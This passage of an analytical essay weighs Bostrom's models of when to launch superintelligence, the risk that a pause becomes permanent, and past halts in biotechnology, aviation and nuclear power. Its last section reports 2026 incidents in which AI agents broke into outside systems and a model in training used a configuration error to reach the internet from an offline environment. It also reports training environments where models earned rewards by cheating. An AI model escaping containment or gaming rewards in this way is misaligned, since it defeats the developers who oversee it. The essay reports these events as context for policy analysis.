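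Deaths during a pause count against it only if superintelligence would have prevented them, and other medicine might prevent some of them too. Bostrom gives the example of a breakthrough that slows age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry less risk of dying than waiting ten years does today. He works out how such a breakthrough would affect the best launch date, but not how likely it is. Anyone who thinks it fairly likely should accept a longer delay than those in his main results.

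### Objections to counting only the living

Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that future generations matter, but in the new paper he leaves them for later research. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom calls this decision "a kind of deniability clause". Haggstrom argues that policymakers might act on the paper's conclusions, and that Bostrom could then say he was only working out what one moral view implies.

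Bostrom writes that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. In reply to readers, he added that he does not think the person-affecting view is the whole truth, and that it helps to examine one part of ethics at a time. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it makes the results only one input to a decision. The results also change a great deal when people care even a little about those who come later. If people in the 50 and 10 per cent example would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to about 6 per cent.

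Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the models assume. He guesses that most would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but his point about consent does not depend on one. A heart patient agrees to the operation, but a launch would put eight billion people at risk, including healthy children who could have waited decades. Haggstrom thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent first.

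Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his models can also stand for the share of people a launch would kill. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, more than the 40 people could expect without a launch, so the simplest model favours launching. Almost everyone would call such a launch an atrocity. Yet for anyone who cares about future generations, a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies is even worse, because the survivors of the first launch could have children and rebuild.

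Bostrom has given three replies. The first is that the 97 per cent figure shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable, and that his later models include more factors. This is true, but those models can still recommend launching at a risk of about 20 per cent, and few people would agree to kill a fifth of humanity so that the rest could live longer.

He also says that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the results are the same. This distinction may help defend a government that fails to stop a launch, but it is a weaker defence for the developer who carries one out. His third reply is that even a fair lottery would leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives, and some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. That objection counts against the certain deaths of 97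 per cent, but a failed launch would make outcomes equal only by killing everyone.

### State risk and transition risk

Including future generations changes what counts as a loss from waiting. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, the aim is to maximise humanity's chance of survival by weighing two kinds of risk. State risk builds up as long as people remain in a situation, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes only once, when people leave that situation, for example by launching a superintelligence that could protect them from other threats.

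Suppose humanity waits *t* years to launch and faces a yearly state risk *s* during the wait, while the transition risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a yearly rate *r*. The chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is e^(−*st*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)). A longer wait lowers the chance of surviving until the launch but raises the chance of surviving the launch itself. The best time to launch is when the transition risk has fallen to *s*/(*s* + *r*).

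If the risk again starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, with a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the best delay is about 38 years. The risk at launch is then just under 1 per cent. Humanity's chance of survival is about 95 per cent, compared with 81 per cent if it launches after 9.4 years. But at the death rate Bostrom assumes, about three fifths of the people alive today would die during the longer wait.

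The results differ mainly because each year of waiting carries a 2.5 per cent chance of death in one model and a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction in the other. In the second model, new generations replace people who die during the wait, and, as in *Astronomical Waste*, a few decades matter little compared with the whole future. Someone who gives weight to both views might choose a delay between 9 and 38 years, but the models don't determine how much weight each view deserves.

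The result also depends on the state risk, which nobody can measure well. At 1 per cent a year, the best delay is about 17 years and the transition risk at launch is about 9 per cent. A government that fears for its own survival may use a figure that high even if the risk to humanity is much lower. Suppose a new safety technique then cuts the transition risk from 12 to 8 per cent. The government would launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the transition risk was below 1 per cent. Publishing the technique could therefore make a catastrophe more likely.

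Binder's model assumes that a successful launch ends state risk, and its simplest version keeps that risk constant until then. Bostrom thinks the world might become more dangerous shortly before superintelligence arrives, because less advanced AI could help people make biological weapons or provoke a major war. This added danger would favour a shorter pause at that stage on either view.

### Wealth and danger

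Many economists see faster growth as the main benefit of advanced AI. According to Bostrom, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner's choice depends strongly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people as they get richer.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a life at today's income is worth 4 and every doubling of income adds 0.7. Ten doublings would bring the total to 11, and a planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 64 per cent to get there. But if no income could raise the total above 5, the planner would accept a risk of at most 20 per cent.

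In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) study "transformative AI", which can do every economically valuable task better than people. They ask how much risk a planner should tolerate in exchange for faster growth once such AI has taken over the main decisions. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If nobody can reduce the risk to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop the technology at all. This changes only if extra consumption can keep adding value without limit, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety.

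Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety research. Their results support this conclusion more directly than they support a delay, because governments could pay for more research without slowing AI down.

The contrast with Bostrom's results comes partly from what people stand to gain. A tenth house adds less to most people's lives than a tenth healthy decade. Bostrom reports that the acceptable total risk in Jones's model is much higher once AI can also reduce mortality, which fits this explanation. How much people lose by waiting therefore depends heavily on whether AI would mainly make them richer or keep them alive.

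Slower growth may also be dangerous in itself. *Existential Risk and Growth*, a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner that Bostrom summarises, suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Faster growth could therefore improve humanity's long-run chances of survival even if it raised the risk for a while.

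Suppose, again with invented figures, that the dangerous period ends when average income has quadrupled. At 2 per cent growth, this takes 70 years, and a catastrophe risk of 0.2 per cent a year adds up to about 13 per cent. At 4 per cent growth, it takes 35 years. If the faster growth raises the yearly risk to 0.3 per cent, the total is about 10 per cent, so faster growth is safer. If it raises the yearly risk to 0.5 per cent, the total is about 16 per cent, and slower growth is safer.

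Aschenbrenner's argument depends on rich societies spending money on safety, and it concerns growth in general. A government that stops one dangerous line of research may barely slow the rest of the economy, so the dangerous period would last little longer. But if AI becomes the main source of growth, a long halt to AI would also delay the wealth that is supposed to pay for protection.

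## Whether a halt could become permanent

The downsides of waiting described so far are those of a temporary delay. The second premise of the argument for waiting is that a society that stops building a technology can start again later. If it cannot, stopping is itself irreversible.

### What permanent stagnation means

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defines permanent stagnation as a future in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. This could happen if civilisation collapsed and never recovered, collapsed and recovered in an endless cycle, or levelled off far below its potential. A permanent AI halt would most likely be a case of levelling off.

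Bostrom counts permanent stagnation, like extinction, as an existential catastrophe. But *Astronomical Waste* leaves it out of the best-known calculation by assuming that the delay ends. Critics who say that advocates of caution ignore permanent stagnation are therefore only partly right.

The definition is demanding. Suppose people never build superintelligence but still cure most cancers, end extreme poverty and live to 110 in good health. If maturity requires superintelligence, that world has stagnated permanently, although most people alive today would be glad to live in it. A halt that also stopped progress in computing and much of science would be far worse. Anyone who warns of a permanent halt should say which of these worlds they mean.

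In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill argues that progress could stall for centuries or longer even without a halt. New ideas are getting harder to find, he says, so countries have kept progress going only by putting more and more people into research, which they may be unable to do once populations shrink. He discusses stagnation alongside extinction and the collapse of civilisation, largely because humanity might die out before progress resumed. It could be stuck with the means to make a deadly virus but without the means to defend itself against one.

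### How a halt could outlast its purpose

People can postpone something for ever without deciding to. Bostrom gives the example of someone who resolves to swim but balks at the cold water. Ordinary discounting could explain this only if the swimmer discounted the future by about 50 per cent a minute. A better explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount steeply over a short wait and much more gently after that. If they treated superintelligence the same way, they would postpone the launch each time its date arrived.

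Suppose a launch imposes a cost of 10 in the year it happens and brings benefits of 15 a year later, and people count everything after the current year at half its value. Launching now looks like a loss of 2.5, because the benefits count for only 7.5. Launching next year looks like a gain of 2.5, because the cost is also halved, to 5. People therefore sincerely plan to launch next year, but when next year comes, they put it off again.

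Bostrom points out that something similar can happen even if nobody is inconsistent, because the people in charge change. Suppose the decision-makers are always about 50 years old, and each wants the launch to happen when they are about 75. In 2030 they choose 2055. By 2055 other 50-year-olds have taken over, and they choose 2080.

New groups of people can keep extending a halt only while each group still gains by waiting. For someone who cares only about their own life expectancy, another year's wait is worthwhile if safety research reduces the risk that year by more than their own chance of dying during it. If that chance is 0.2 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 2 per cent. A risk that starts at 50 per cent falls to that level in about 31 years, however often new people take over. Changing cohorts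 can therefore explain a long delay, but an endless one needs another cause, such as decision-makers who stop believing the risk estimates.

Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent endless procrastination in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

Stigma could also prolong a halt. In Bostrom's view, a government moratorium is more likely to last too long if it grows out of a mass political movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it on technical grounds. Stigma undermines the fourth premise, that someone will be willing to act on what people learn. Even if researchers proved that a method of control worked, the halt would continue in a country where any minister who proposed a restart would lose their job. Campaigners therefore face a difficult choice, because the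 moral condemnation that may be most effective at winning a halt may also be most likely to make it outlast the danger.

The staff of an agency that enforces a halt would have their own reasons to continue it, since their jobs and powers would depend on it. Governments would probably ask them whether the danger had passed. An official who approves a restart takes the blame if it goes wrong, but hardly anyone blames an official when a patient dies because a cure came ten years late. If nothing bad happens during the halt, its defenders can say it is working. Bostrom adds that a strong system of control could push society in a totalitarian direction. Citizens might then be unable to end the halt even if most of them wanted to.

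Investors and engineers might also move on during a halt. The pseudonymous author wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that two forces drive AI forward: rising investment and Moore's law, the long-run trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would break that momentum and probably bring on an "AI winter", a period when funding and interest dry up, leaving only Moore's law to drive AI forward.

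This plausibly explains a long delay, but it does not show that the delay would be permanent. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10 million in 25 years, which a university could raise without eager investors. The argument is stronger against a halt that also covers computing. As Bostrom describes it, the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose extends to the computing infrastructure for advanced AI and to research on better algorithms. A ban that broad would hold back the progress that makes a restart cheaper.

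How quickly skills disappear depends on what researchers do during the pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause in which a company stops research on making AI more capable and moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them. If other companies do not follow, it resumes training. Engineers who have spent a year testing the safety of large models could probably go back to training them within weeks.

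Population decline would work much more slowly. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones asks what happens to growth if it depends on people having ideas and the population keeps shrinking. In the simplest version of such a model, knowledge grows at a rate *g* today and population shrinks at a constant rate *η*. The growth rate of knowledge then falls in proportion to the population, and knowledge can never exceed e^(*g*/*η*) times its present level. If *g* is 2 per cent and *η* is 1 per cent, the limit is about 7.4 times the present level.

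The ceiling is much lower if ideas also get harder to find. Suppose that each time knowledge doubles, society needs eight times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate. With the same figures, knowledge then never doubles. Living standards level off while the population shrinks towards zero, an outcome Jones calls the "Empty Planet". He also finds that a society that waits too long to adopt the best policy on births can become trapped in it.

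A shrinking population would have fewer researchers. AI could do some of their work, so a halt during the decline would remove one way to make up for the loss. But a population that shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year takes nearly 140 years to halve. Half of today's population would be about four billion, roughly the number of people alive in the mid-1970s, when engineers were already making microprocessors. Population decline could make it harder to end a halt that had already lasted for centuries, but it does not explain why a ten-year pause would last that long.

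### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause, each more likely than the one before to become permanent. In the first, the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This pause needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, unless the competitor agrees to stop too. It is short because the leader is only a few months ahead.

Anthropic's delay in late 2026 resembles this kind. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the company postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. It moved dozens of engineers to safety, security and compliance, and continued smaller-scale research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would extend the pause if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by then. The company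 judges whether that progress is sufficient, but its rivals and shareholders give it strong reasons not to extend the pause for ever. Six weeks is far too short to test whether a pause would scare off investors.

A government moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom sees a greater risk that it would stay in place after it should have ended. A law could instead allow a developer to build superintelligence once it meets certain safety standards. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory, but that officials would struggle to write precise enough criteria. If the criteria were vague, a regulator could reject every application for decades even though nobody had voted for a ban.

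Bostrom considers an international prohibition the kind of halt most likely to become permanent, because if states enforced it strictly, nobody could continue the work anywhere. If they enforced it loosely, AI development would continue in secret programmes and in the least cooperative states. He sees less danger in a narrower agreement. For example, if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres were idle.

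Bostrom's comparison shows a conflict between making a halt effective and making sure it ends. A leading company's pause ends when its competitors catch up, so a company with a three-month lead cannot give safety researchers ten years if they need them. An international treaty could give them that time by suppressing competition, but the same suppression could also make the halt last a hundred years.

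A fixed expiry date reduces this conflict, since governments then have to act to continue the halt rather than to end it, but they can still keep renewing it. A condition based on what competitors do has a different weakness. Irving notes that a company that promises to pause under certain conditions has to act on ambiguous evidence about how others will respond, which companies seldom do. A promise to resume under certain conditions could have the same problem.

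### Why "for ever" is hard to achieve

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, argues that people worry far too much about a permanent halt. She thinks that if people stopped developing AI, the risk of their not restarting for an extremely long time is low, because later generations are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She also suspects that those who worry see themselves as much more capable of acting than later generations.

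Grace's argument is stronger because a permanent halt has to hold everywhere and in every generation. Suppose each of 50 countries independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of restarting in any year. The chance that at least one restarts is about 5 per cent a year, so the halt lasts about 20 years on average. If one world authority controls the decision and has the same 0.1 per cent chance of allowing a restart each year, the halt lasts 1,000 years on average. Several of the mechanisms above are therefore dangerous mainly when combined with global enforcement, since stigma or timid officials in one country cannot keep the rest of the world from building.

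Each year, people would have a small chance of ending such a halt but no chance of reversing extinction. This difference favours caution. But humanity could also die out from another cause before people end the halt. If *e* is the yearly chance that people end the halt and *d* is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, the chance that extinction comes first is about *d*/(*d* + *e*). That is about 9 per cent if *e* is 1 per cent and *d* is 0.1 per cent, and 50 per cent if both are 0.1 per cent. A halt that people would certainly have ended one day, had they survived, may therefore be permanent in effect, which is the danger that MacAskill sees in a long stagnation.

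Relying on a defector is also uncomfortable for anyone who supports a halt for safety reasons, because the first country to break a treaty might well be one of the least careful. Bostrom mentions an extreme case where the halt holds until people can run superintelligence on ordinary consumer hardware, when nobody can govern it. In such cases humanity escapes stagnation but may face a greater risk at launch than it would have when the halt began.

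Grace's reply is also much less convincing on a person-affecting view. At the death rate Bostrom assumes, only about 8 per cent of the people alive at the start of a halt would still be alive a century later. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* reports that on The a16z Show in November 2026 Bostrom again suggested that his estimate of up to 1,400 years of life might be conservative. If the estimate is right, nearly everyone now alive would lose those years whether the halt ended in 2150 or became permanent.

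### How large a chance is too large

The dam example can include the risk that a halt becomes permanent. Building at once was worth 22, and waiting for the study was worth 60. If there is a chance *s* that the government can never resume, waiting is worth 60(1 − *s*), because never building yields nothing. This is less than 22 only if *s* is above about 63 per cent, so the government should wait even if it is slightly more likely than not to lose the chance to build.

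The limit is much stricter when the delay removes only a small risk of extinction. In this further example, survival with a successful launch is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. A delay reduces the risk at launch from *p*₀ to *p*₁ but adds a chance *s* of permanent stagnation. If stagnation keeps a share *v* of the value of success, the delay is better than an immediate launch when

(1 − *s*)(1 − *p*₁) + *sv* > 1 − *p*₀

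As long as *v* is below 1 − *p*₁, this means

*s* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₁ − *v*)

If stagnation is as bad as extinction, *v* is 0. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of permanent stagnation for each of four reductions in risk.

| Reduction in the risk at launch | If stagnation is as bad as extinction | If stagnation keeps half the value of success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 20% | 38% | 100% |
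| 20% to 10% | 11% | 25% |
| 10% to 5% | 5% | 11% |
| 2% to 1% | 1% | 2% |

In the top right cell, never launching is exactly as good as launching at once, because a guaranteed half of the value is worth the same as a 50 per cent chance of all of it. If the initial risk were above 50 per cent, even a halt that was certain to be permanent would be better than an immediate launch.

The table helps show where wolajacy and Grace disagree. In wolajacy's view, never developing superintelligence is worse than a moderate existential risk, which means *v* is below 1 − *p*₀. If stagnation keeps half the value of success, this is true for any risk under 50 per cent, but if it keeps nine tenths, it is true only for risks under 10 per cent. To reject an actual pause, wolajacy also needs *s* to be fairly high. Grace calls the stakes of overregulation minuscule compared with those of regulating too little.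 If *s* is 1 per cent and a delay reduces the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, the benefit is about eleven times the expected loss from stagnation, even if stagnation is as bad as extinction. But if the delay only reduces the risk from 2 to 1 per cent, the two are almost equal.

A halt that becomes entrenched may still end, so the chance of a permanent halt can be much lower than the chance of entrenchment. Suppose the chance of entrenchment is 20 per cent, which is above the 11 per cent limit for a delay that reduces the risk at launch from 20 to 10 per cent. If an entrenched halt has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, and the extinction risk from other causes is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 9 per cent chance of dying out before the halt ends. The effective chance of permanence is then 9 per cent of 20 per cent, or slightly under 2 per cent, and the delay is clearly worthwhile.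 If the halt has only a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year and the other extinction risk is 1 per cent a year, the effective chance is about 18 per cent, and the delay does more harm than good. Both calculations assume that the risk at launch is still 10 per cent when the halt ends, which would be optimistic if a reckless defector ended it.

The figure for *s* should also include only the chance of stagnation that the delay *adds*. Going ahead could lead to a permanent ban too, for instance if an early system killed thousands of people and the survivors outlawed the technology. If that chance is 5 per cent, and stagnation is again as bad as extinction, an immediate launch with a 20 per cent risk is worth 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 instead of 0.8. A delay that lowers the risk to 10 per cent is worthwhile if its own chance of becoming permanent is below about 16 per cent.

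Some halts reduce risk more than others but are also harder to end. Suppose a short pause lowers the risk of extinction from 20 to 15 per cent and has a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming permanent, while a strict treaty lowers the risk to 5 per cent but has a 15 per cent chance of becoming permanent. If a permanent halt is as bad as extinction, the best option is the one most likely to avoid both. That chance is 80 per cent for launching at once, about 85 per cent for the short pause and about 81 per cent for the treaty. If the governments that signed the treaty could reduce its chance of becoming permanent to 5 per cent, the treaty would be the best option, at about 90 per cent. An advocate of a strict treaty may therefore gain more by making it easier to end than by making it slightly better at reducing risk.

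All these figures for *s* are invented, because nobody has measured it. A rough estimate is enough if the risk of launching is high. A person who expects a delay to lower that risk from 50 to 20 per cent can support it whether *s* is 2 or 30 per cent. A person who puts the risk at 2 per cent and expects a delay to halve it can support the delay only if they are about 99 per cent confident that the halt will end, or if they think life without superintelligence would still be good.

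## How long past halts lasted

The argument's second premise is that people who delay can still go ahead later. Scientists and governments have halted many activities outside AI, and those cases show how often this was true and how long people waited before going ahead.

### Halts that ended within six years

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The postponement was to last until researchers had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. It ended after seven months, in February 1975, when about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar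 in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead under safeguards matched to the estimated risk.

Those seven months produced a plan for containment, which included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, but little new evidence about the hazards. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued strict rules in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later, as experiments went on without causing harm. Much of the learning therefore came after the halt, from cautious work that people could still stop.

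In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of mostly lay residents studied them. The board recommended allowing the experiments with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977.

Flu researchers had more trouble ending their pause on time. In January 2012, after two teams had made bird flu spread between ferrets, 39 scientists announced a 60-day pause in such work so that governments and the public could discuss it. They ended it a year later.

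The US government imposed its own halt in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Funding was to resume once officials had a new policy for deciding which of these studies to support. The halt affected 21 projects at first, and the NIH later exempted ten of them. An advisory board concluded that only a small part of the research was worrying enough to need extra review. In December 2017 the government lifted the halt and introduced a review process for the riskiest proposals.

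In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy. He gave them 120 days, and they missed the deadline. A halt that lasts until a document is finished can continue simply because the document is late.

The European Union's halt on genetically modified (GM) crops lasted longer, although no law established it. The EU approved its last GM product under the old rules in October 1998. The following June, five governments said they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The EU adopted those rules in 2003, and in May 2004 the European Commission approved imports of an insect-resistant sweet corn. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused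 undue delay.

The halt formally lasted about five and a half years, but little changed for European farmers when it ended. Since then the EU has approved only one new GM crop for cultivation, a potato grown for starch, which its maker withdrew from Europe within two years. The only GM crop that EU farmers grow commercially is a maize approved in 1998. In 2010 the Commission summarised 25 years of EU-funded research and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. Five years later the EU nevertheless made it easier for member states to ban their cultivation, and more than half did so in all or part of their territory. A halt can therefore meet its exit condition and officially end without most people regaining the option they lost.

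### Halts that lasted for decades

In April 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, because of the noise. In tests over Oklahoma City in 1964, about a quarter of residents had said they could never learn to live with sonic booms. The ban had no expiry date or exit condition. A 2018 law required the FAA to review it every two years from 2020, but the ban stayed in place. In June 2025, 52 years after it began, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it and replace it with noise limits, to be finalized within two years. The order did not itself end the ban, because the FAA has to change its regulations to do that.

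Engineers have since made progress on quieter supersonic flight. In January 2025 the company Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground, and NASA has built another to turn the boom into a soft thump. But the ban applied to speed rather than noise, so manufacturers could not sell even a quieter aircraft for supersonic flights across America. This gave companies little reason to do the research that might have ended the ban sooner, whereas a limit on noise would have encouraged it.

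Several countries have decided to phase out nuclear power, mainly because of fear of accidents and concern about waste. After a referendum in 1980, the Swedish parliament decided to close all the country's reactors by 2010. In June 2010 it voted by 174 to 172 to allow replacements. Belgium banned new reactors in 2003 and planned to close its existing ones by 2025, but its parliament repealed the ban in May 2025. Germany banned new reactors in 2002 and closed its last three in April 2023. These laws set dates for closing reactors but no conditions under which new ones could be built.

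Sweden and Belgium changed their minds mostly because of concern about climate change and energy supply, which had little to do with their original reasons for phasing out nuclear power. Changing the law was easier than restoring the industry. No new reactor has started up in Sweden since 1985. In Belgium, five of the seven reactors closed between 2022 and 2025, two of them after parliament had repealed the phase-out.

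The halt on commercial whaling had a deadline for review. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, whose members are governments, voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from 1986. Hunting had badly depleted many species, and nobody had reliable estimates of how many whales were left. The commission promised to assess the effects of the halt by 1990 and to consider setting other limits.

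The commission's scientists then developed the method they had been asked for, which set catches while allowing for uncertainty about whale numbers. The commission accepted it in 1994 but has never used it. The halt had begun as a delay, but by then many member governments opposed all commercial whaling, so better estimates could not change their votes. Changing a catch limit takes three quarters of the votes, so a minority can keep the moratorium in place. Norway, which had formally objected, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, Iceland followed in 2006, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same.

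Limits on embryo research show how much the institution in charge can matter. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory. At about that point the first trace of the body's axis appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Parliament made the limit law in 1990 and set no condition for ending it. For 25 years it hardly restricted anyone, because embryos in the laboratory died after about a week. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and then stopped because of the limit.

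The International Society for Stem Cell Research had adopted the same limit in its guidelines in 2006. In 2021, once the limit had begun to matter, the society relaxed it to allow case-by-case review. Its guidelines cannot override British law. The UK's fertility regulator proposed a 28-day limit in November 2024, but only Parliament can change the law.

### What close votes show

These cases are famous, perhaps because they lasted unusually long or ended unusually well. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff used a more systematic method in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). He studied more than 800 policies that US states had put to referendums since 1900, all with votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Measures that barely pass should on average resemble those that barely fail, so later differences between the two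 groups are probably due to the vote itself.

A century later, just under 80 per cent of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that barely failed, so passing raised a policy's chance of being in force by about 40 percentage points. The gap between the groups narrowed mostly in the first few decades, as some of the failed measures passed on another attempt. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, also found repeat attempts in votes on land preservation. Places where a measure narrowly failed went on to hold more of these votes and pass more measures.

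Freitas-Groff's data best fit the explanation that policies last because people stop paying attention to them. He found no evidence that voters came to agree with a policy once it was in place, or that policies built up their own support. Inattention could keep a halt in place even without stigma or an agency protecting its powers, and even if hardly anyone wanted the halt.

The results strengthen the case for putting an expiry date in any law that imposes a halt, because inattention would then end the halt instead of prolonging it. An expiry date is still weak protection when an organised group remains attentive, as the repeated extensions of the American moratorium on spaceflight rules show. The same inertia affects halts that voters narrowly reject, since more than 60 per cent of the failed measures were not in force a century later.

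A halt to AI would probably not last as long as the average policy in the study, because policies that attracted more public interest tended not to last as long, and people would have strong financial reasons to keep asking for AI. Freitas-Groff's smaller samples of laws passed by Congress and referendums abroad showed a similar pattern, although proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. None of his cases was a worldwide ban on a technology.

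### The AI halts of 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's most powerful models, barring all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that officials feared hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

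The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, then lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release, and to work with other companies on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Liron Shapira, a podcaster who wants AI development paused, called the government's reasoning "boneheaded" in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable* but welcomed the precedent. The episode is a precedent for withdrawing a product quickly, but a weaker one for halting development, because the controls did not require Anthropic to stop training new models.

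OpenAI's halts did affect training. In July, AI agents that it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This form of training rewards a model for successful attempts. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites as reasons for slowing down both the break-in and early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. During the pause, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring of its models' activity. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

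OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while it tested the new safeguards on smaller ones. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

About three weeks after that restart, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this wider pause ended on 1 October, when training resumed. OpenAI disclosed the restart 22 days later, on 23 October.

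OpenAI learned a lot from these pauses. After the July break-in, it cut most of its training systems' connections to the internet but kept a few for services such as logging and authentication. It later set AI agents to attack those services, and they found flaws in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The September escape suggests that the August restart came too early, even though the company had met its own conditions for restarting.

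Outsiders still cannot be sure that the second restart was better judged. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

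OpenAI's short halt had a clear end, but the narrower restriction that followed has a vague one. The company now trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet and intends to continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company has not said what those improvements would look like.

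Anthropic separately paused some of its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, after its own models broke into outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the pause covered the higher-risk environments and lasted several weeks, while engineers built a program to detect and block escape attempts. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or an improved version of the program.

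An earlier freeze, in April, covered changes to the environments but not training itself. It lasted about a month, and Anthropic found problems in over 10 per cent of the environments, including broken tasks and ones where a model could earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic would not use any of these environments again until it was fixed. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work that spring, with strict criteria for when each team could return. Most teams had met the criteria by early summer.

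### What went with a short halt

The table compares the halts by length and by what it took to end them.

| Halt | Length | Condition for ending it | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | None published | US government |
| OpenAI, from July | 2 weeks; longer for the largest run | Stronger security | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | Stronger security | OpenAI |
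| Recombinant DNA | 7 months | Hazards assessed or contained | Scientists |
| Cambridge experiments | 7 months | Report by a residents' board | City council |
| Bird flu experiments | 1 year | 60 days | Scientists |
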